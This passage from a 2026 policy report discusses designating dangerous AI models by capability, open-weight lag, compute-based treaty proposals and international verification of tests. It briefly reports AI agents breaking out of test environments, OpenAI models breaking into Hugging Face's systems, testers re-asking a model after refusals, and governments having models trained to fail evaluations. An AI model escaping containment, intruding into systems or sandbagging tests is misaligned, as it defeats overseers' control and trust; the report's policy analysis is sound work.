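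Open-weight models were slower to catch up. In June, GLM-5.2 was still at the level of closed models from February, and CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.3 came closer in at least one respect. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before users receive the update. In a report dated October 29, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Less than seven months earlier, the ability to produce Firefox exploits had helped set Mythos Preview apart from its predecessor. The two tests differed, though, and do not establish that the models are equally capable.

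The lag figure does not settle the matter either. Counting back six to seven months from Epoch AI's October measurement gives about the time Mythos Preview appeared, but counting back from Z.ai's August announcement gives January or February, before that release. So as of early December 2026, it is uncertain whether any open-weight model has fully matched Mythos Preview.

### What designation can do once weights are public

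A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model or enforce safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, the testers asked again a few times.

Deleting a dangerous model does not solve the problem either. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, argues that nobody can currently prove that all copies of a model are gone, even if the developer never released it. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Once a dangerous model is public, governments that want to contain it would have to monitor the hardware that can run it, including small clusters, which would be far more intrusive than monitoring a few large training sites.

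The most useful time to designate an open-weight model is therefore before release. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work, Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A government could have used the delay to test the model and warn maintainers whose software was vulnerable. But the White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

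Designation after release still has some uses. In the EU, providers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duties as other providers. These duties also affect the provider's next, unreleased version. The law could also require companies that offer the model as an online service to monitor their customers, although a determined attacker can run a private copy instead.

Designating a closed model can also give defenders a deadline. If officials had designated Mythos Preview in April 2026 and assumed that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, they could have told hospitals and utilities to prepare for an open-weight equivalent to arrive between August and November. The estimate might have been somewhat early, but an early warning would have done little harm.

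### When defences improve

Better defences can reduce a capability's marginal risk (the harm it adds to what attackers could do without it) even if the model stays the same.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed in 10% of them with existing models, or 11% with a new one. The new model adds ten successful attacks a year. If maintainers then repair enough software to cut the success rates to 1% and 1.1%, the new model adds only one. A regulator concerned with marginal risk could reasonably relax the duties attached to the model, since they now prevent a tenth as much harm for the same compliance cost.

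Open models can contribute to this improvement. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The article also quotes Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

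The danger from an attack depends heavily on how quickly machines are repaired. Suppose an attack works only on machines that lack a particular update. If half of the remaining machines install it each month, fewer than 2% are still vulnerable after six months, but if only a tenth do, 53% are. A national average could therefore look reassuring while most hospitals were still exposed. As Epoch AI's Firefox result indicates, publishing a repair can also show attackers where the flaw is before users are protected.

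Defenders have even fewer options in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein model may not make it easy to find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

Marginal risk also depends on price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A regulator who compared only the models' capabilities would miss this added risk.

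### Four ways to keep the line current

Legislators can keep the capability level fixed, tie it to the best current models (as the EU does), require regular reviews, or let each designation expire. Suppose a regulator had designated Mythos Preview in April 2026 and nobody had modified it since. The table shows its status in April 2028 under each rule, assuming the best models keep improving. The time limits are invented.

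| Rule | Mythos Preview in April 2028 | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Still designated, along with every model that has matched it | It stays in the category |
| No more than a year behind the best models | Out since about April 2027 | It leaves automatically |
| Review every six months | In or out, depending on the fourth review | Depends on the default written into the rule |
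| Expiry after two years | Out, unless officials renew the designation | It leaves automatically |

A fixed level tracks the danger most closely. But even at the slow rate of progress, training an equivalent model in April 2028 would cost about an eighteenth as much as in 2026, so the category could become very large. Companies would then press officials to raise the level, as they did with computer exports.

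A relative level keeps the category small, but it releases a model just as smaller developers become able to build equivalents.

Regular reviews let officials consider whether defences have improved and whether an open-weight equivalent exists, but they require staff, evidence and working tests. Under an expiry rule, officials have to produce fresh evidence to renew a designation, which protects companies from designations that officials have forgotten. However, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model's designation lapse by missing a deadline.

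The best approach is probably to fix the capability level at which a model enters the category and regularly review the duties that follow. If an equally capable open-weight model were public by April 2028, strict protection of Mythos Preview's weights would achieve little, and officials could drop that requirement. Reporting attacks that involve the model would still help defenders and be much less burdensome, so that duty could continue. Expiry dates make sense for restrictions on who may use a model, because these impose the greatest burden and lose most of their effect once an equivalent is available to everyone.

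## Whether capability tests can support an international agreement

A government that designates a model can order its own developers to hand over evidence, and its courts can settle disputes about the result. It has no such power over a laboratory in another country. States that wanted to rely on each other's designations would therefore need a shared definition of the dangerous capability, access to the model, and a test result that the other side could reproduce. They would also need protection for commercial and military secrets, someone to settle disputes, and the result early enough to act on it.

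### What states have agreed

Governments first promised to work on common thresholds in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the thresholds would cover severe risks, including models helping people build biological and chemical weapons. *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), an AP report in The Star, quotes a second danger from the statement, that a model could "evade human oversight". China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

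At the same summit, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. The UK government reported that the companies would take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. One of the 16 was the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, although the Chinese government stayed out of the effort to set common thresholds.

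Companies have written their own thresholds, but governments have not agreed on common ones. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

Governments became more specific in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments. On September 21 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states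 "when capability thresholds are crossed". That would be designation by capability at the international level, but they did not specify the capabilities, the tests or who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. The United States, China, the UK, Japan and India had not signed by September 22, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

The UK and Japan signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on November 9, with seven other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Two and a half years after the Seoul summit, that framework had still not been established. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither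 did Google.

Several governments also want a permanent body. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board that would evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Its prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board has no legal power over banks, but every year it publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. Bank supervisors score the banks on published measures, such as size and links to other banks, and national authorities make the listed ones hold more capital. This is a fairly close precedent for designating AI models, except that the bank scores rest largely on audited accounts, and dangerous capabilities have no equivalent. On December 3 Canada's AI minister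 was still arguing that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). The dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls it the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to the subject. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

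The United States has been the main opponent. It rejected any push to regulate AI during the September meetings in New York, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The White House has instead agreed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leading companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes this as a path towards self-regulation. The EU is nevertheless renewing its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Brussels hopes the midterm elections have weakened President Trump enough to make agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. The British prime minister also wants to broker a deal during Britain's G20 presidency, but *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) warns that he needs the support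 of both the United States and China.

### Can two states get the same result?

Governments and companies do not yet mean the same thing by a dangerous capability. The American category covers only cyber skills above a classified threshold, the EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, and testers use words such as "hardened" in different senses. States could avoid much of this confusion by defining a capability through a task. For example, a model might count as dangerous if it takes over a specified simulated network using set tools, time and budget. This is feasible for cyberattack, but in biology the corresponding task would be a long laboratory trial with hundreds of volunteers.

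The best practical experience comes from the international network of government AI safety institutes. It grew out of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU signed but China did not. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in late 2024 on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its skill in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. Small differences in the teams' methods and in how they had optimised the model affected the scores.

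In a second exercise, institutes tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, gave harmful answers on subjects such as crime and privacy. They tested the models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages, as did the reliability of the AI model that marked the answers, compared with human markers. Some translated questions also needed changes to make sense in the local culture. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents on tasks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattack. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests.

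These exercises were useful practice, but they do not show how often two governments would disagree about whether a model crosses a danger threshold, because the institutes were not trying to make that judgment. More encouragingly, the British and American institutes separately judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be close to those of Opus 4.6. Comparing a model with a well-known one probably helps institutes agree, because a weak set of tools lowers both models' scores.

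#### One model, two budgets

Two states testing the same model in good faith could reach opposite results if they set different time limits. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK's hardest simulated network in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A state that let each run continue for two days would record 12 successes, while one that stopped each run after five hours to save money would record none.

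Whether a model is designated can also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a weaker model succeeds in 4% of attempts, and the treaty designates any model that succeeds at least once. State A, which makes 10 attempts, is less likely to designate the model than State B, which makes 100.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of seeing at least one success | 1 − 0.96^10 = 34% | 1 − 0.96^100 = 98% |
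| Most likely verdict | Not designated | Designated |

The two states would reach opposite verdicts about two times in three, even though neither had made a mistake. State A should report that it could not rule out the capability, because ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. State A would be wrong to report the failures as a finding of safety.

An agreement could prevent this by fixing the time limit, the tools and a minimum number of attempts, and by treating a model as designated until someone has made that many attempts. Ruling out a 2% success rate with 95% confidence takes 149 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, those attempts would cost about $25,000, which almost any government could afford. Building the network would cost more, but states could share it. In biology, few states could afford to repeat another state's trial.

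### Access to the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, but a foreign government can test a closed model properly only if the developer gives it access and switches off the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers agreeing to do this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers of access among the gaps in the country's rules. The EU has such powers, at least over models on its market.

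This makes access unequal between the two leading countries. American officials can already test China's leading published models as thoroughly as they like, whereas Chinese officials have no comparable access to the best American ones. A mutual right to test would therefore give China much more than it gave the United States. That might attract Beijing to an agreement, but it would also give Washington a reason to refuse one. (China's developers may have stronger models that they have not released, in which case the exchange would be less lopsided.)

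A foreign institute could also lose access to a model halfway through a test. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models in June 2026, Dutch and other European users lost access solely because of a domestic US decision, with no European say or right of appeal, as the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament.

One possible compromise is for foreign testers to work on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the building. The testers would still need to confirm that they had the same model that customers use. If they can read the weights file, they can compute a short digital fingerprint of it and compare that with the fingerprint of the version in use. But when a company runs the model on its own servers, outsiders have to rely on the company to tell them which version that is.

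### Secret tests and dangerous answers

Keeping a test secret protects it from developers and foreign intelligence services, but it also stops other states from reproducing the result. If the National Security Agency declared that a Chinese model had crossed its threshold, the Chinese government could not check the claim.

States could reduce this problem without publishing their questions. They could each run their secret tests on the same few open-weight models and compare the rankings to find out, before a real dispute, whether the tests measured the same thing. A state could also publish a digital fingerprint of its test before using it. If another state later challenged the result, an arbitrator could privately check the test against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it to produce the desired answer.

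Some tests contain dangerous information. A good biology test includes correct answers to the questions that weapon-makers get stuck on, so sharing the answer key would spread the knowledge that the designation is meant to contain. Tests of nuclear weapons knowledge also raise a legal problem. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the recognised nuclear powers may not help other states to make nuclear weapons, so they probably could not share a detailed test on the subject with those states. Even the record of a successful cyber test can contain details of a previously unknown flaw in real software.

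The Paris signatories deal with this by sharing only non-sensitive findings. That is prudent, but it probably leaves out much of the evidence a foreign government would need to check a designation. Testers can sometimes use a harmless substitute, such as the virus in the Massachusetts trial. Cyber testers can wait to share a record until the software's maintainers have fixed the flaw.

A more ambitious remedy comes from nuclear arms control. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began developing equipment to inspect material from warheads without revealing the warheads' design. An instrument measured the contents of a closed container and showed the inspectors only a green or red light. A sealed computer could similarly hold one state's model and another's test, and report only whether the model passed. The nuclear system never went into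 regular use, partly because each side had to trust the equipment, and states would face the same problem with a computer. Ansari argues that hardware for checking AI agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, since no device can resist every attack by a state. Even by that standard, the mechanisms that matter most to a treaty are still the least developed.

### Underreporting and disputes

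A government may prefer its own companies' models to stay below the threshold, because designation would slow down an industry or expose a military project. It could test a model with too few attempts or poor tools, or ask the developer to train the model to fail the tests. This would be hard to prove because none of it requires a false statement.

The best protection against weak testing by a model's home government is to give successes more legal weight than failures. A model that takes over the agreed test network once, under the agreed conditions, has the capability, even if it failed in other parties' tests. A treaty could therefore designate a model as soon as any party demonstrated a success that an arbitrator could repeat. The home government would then gain little from running a weak test, because a rival could run a stronger one.

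Repeating the success guards against the opposite abuse, in which a state invents a result to burden a competitor. But if a model succeeds in only 4% of attempts, the arbitrator would need 74 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. An arbitrator who stopped after ten would probably reject a true claim.

This arrangement fails for models that only their developer and its government can access. Other states would then depend on independent evaluators, or on employees who report what they have seen. The Dutch government and the other Paris signatories promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the companies promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company could use that wording to justify almost any refusal to support an evaluation. Uuk reports that the civil-society groups that want the EU itself to verify developers'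 claims have also asked it to back Canada's board.

Any arbitrator would also have to work quickly. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match the cyber skills of the best closed models, so if a panel took six months to rule, anyone might already be able to download a model with the disputed capability. It would be sensible to copy the EU's rule that duties apply while a company contests its classification. Otherwise a state could escape most of the obligation by disputing every designation.

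### Why treaty proposals mostly limit compute

Detailed draft AI treaties mostly avoid these problems by limiting training compute. Ansari reports three standard reasons for this: large training runs need buildings and power supplies that others can detect, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and inspectors can count compute. A capability has none of these properties until somebody tests for it.

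*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveyed eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open. The other four, all from 2025, by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, set numerical thresholds. The last two columns of the table apply those thresholds to DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25.

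| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Banned | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | Allowed | Banned |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Allowed | Needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Allowed | Needs a licence |

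The strictest ban starts at a thousandth of the compute at which the most lenient bans start. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training at the same compute threshold where the EU only adds duties such as testing and reporting. Compute is a precise unit, but negotiators would still have to agree on how much of it is dangerous, which is partly a judgement about capability.

#### What inspectors could verify

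Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that known chips do only permitted work, that new chips go to monitored sites, and that no hidden sites exist. They consider the first two feasible. Inspectors could watch the chips, measure power and network use, and check declared work by rerunning it. As a last resort, they could cut the power. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the necessary memory, and one, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines.

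Hidden computing sites are the weak point of an agreement based on capability tests. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites can usually spot a site with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a supermarket or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tries to hide it.

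At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100 chips perform roughly 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, 10^25 in a month, 10^26 in ten months and 10^27 in eight years. A proposed ban at 10^27 could therefore probably rely on satellites for some time. To enforce a ban at 10^24, inspectors would have to find sites of 1,000 chips, which could reach the limit in a month. Scher and colleagues accept the need to find such small sites and would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which is the size of the hidden sites in Rahman's simulation of distributed training.

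Limits on training compute also have to fall as training methods improve, so enforcement has to cover ever smaller sites. Meters built into chips might help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Barnett points out that states might also stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Compute is easier to verify than capability, but only for very large training runs and between states that accept intrusive inspection.

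### Capability is known only after training

A compute limit can stop a training run before it produces anything dangerous, but a capability test can only be run on a model that already exists. After a positive result, inspectors who could previously leave ordinary use of AI alone would have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model's weights.

The same reasoning applies to models that could not cause a catastrophe themselves but could do AI research. Barnett counts these as dangerous because they might help to build a successor that could cause one, and might find ways to build it with less compute. A state would have strong reasons to build such a model and could sincerely deny that it was a weapon.

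Testing during development reduces the delay, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. A treaty could require a test each time a run's total compute doubled. If a capability appeared at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the test at 4 × 10^25 would be too early to detect it, and the test at 8 × 10^25 would detect it after the run had overshot by a third. Negotiators could allow for that by setting a warning threshold at an easier task. But someone could steal a saved version of the model before training ends, and further training or better tools could add abilities after the last test.

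### Three designs compared

States could base their obligations on compute alone, on tests alone, or on both, using compute to select models and tests to decide which of those models the obligations should cover.

| Duty | Compute alone | Tests alone | Compute filter, then tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before training | After a trained model passes a test | Before training, and again after a positive test |
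| Sharing of results | Only the size of the run | Possible for any model that the parties can reach | Required for models above the filter |
| Security for the weights | From the first day, for harmless large models too | Possibly after a theft | From the first day, with relief after thorough negative tests |
| Halt | Stops large runs before they finish | Stops release or further training, but leaves copies | Compute limit stops the run; tests help the parties decide whether to raise it |

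Training compute alone would be enough to decide which models states must notify each other about, because other states lose little if a developer's advance estimate of compute is somewhat wrong. It is a poor basis for rules that depend on what a model can do. The parties would spend effort guarding mediocre models that took a lot of compute to train, while a capable model that took less, such as DeepSeek-V3, would fall below most of the proposed limits.

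An agreement based only on capability tests would suit friendly states that already let each other's institutes test their models. They could share the results of cyber tests and warn each other's hospitals and utilities without counting chips. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training matters less for governments willing to settle for much lower assurance. Rival states would gain less from such an agreement, since each could withhold its best model from the other and declare that it had found no dangerous capabilities.

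The combined design is the most promising for notification, sharing of results and security. A filter at 10^25 FLOP would select about 77 models by the end of 2026, if the median forecast made in 2025 is right. Giving each model 149 runs on a shared cyber range would cost about $1.9 million, based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Governments would also have to pay for staff and for replacing the range as models mastered it, but the sum is small compared with the cost of a single large training run.

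The release step needs the most care, because it relies on tests that failed to find a dangerous capability and gives the home government a reason to test badly. Another party should repeat the tests before a model leaves the category, and the release should lapse when the developer trains the model further or better tools appear. The filter would also miss small models, so a party that demonstrated a dangerous capability in one should be able to bring it into the category, much as the European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold.

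A halt would require states to give up a possible military and economic advantage, so each would want strong evidence that its rivals had stopped as well. Repeated successes on an agreed test could help persuade states that a halt was necessary, but they could verify it only by controlling the chips. The United States and China would have to accept inspections of each other's data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how either would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.
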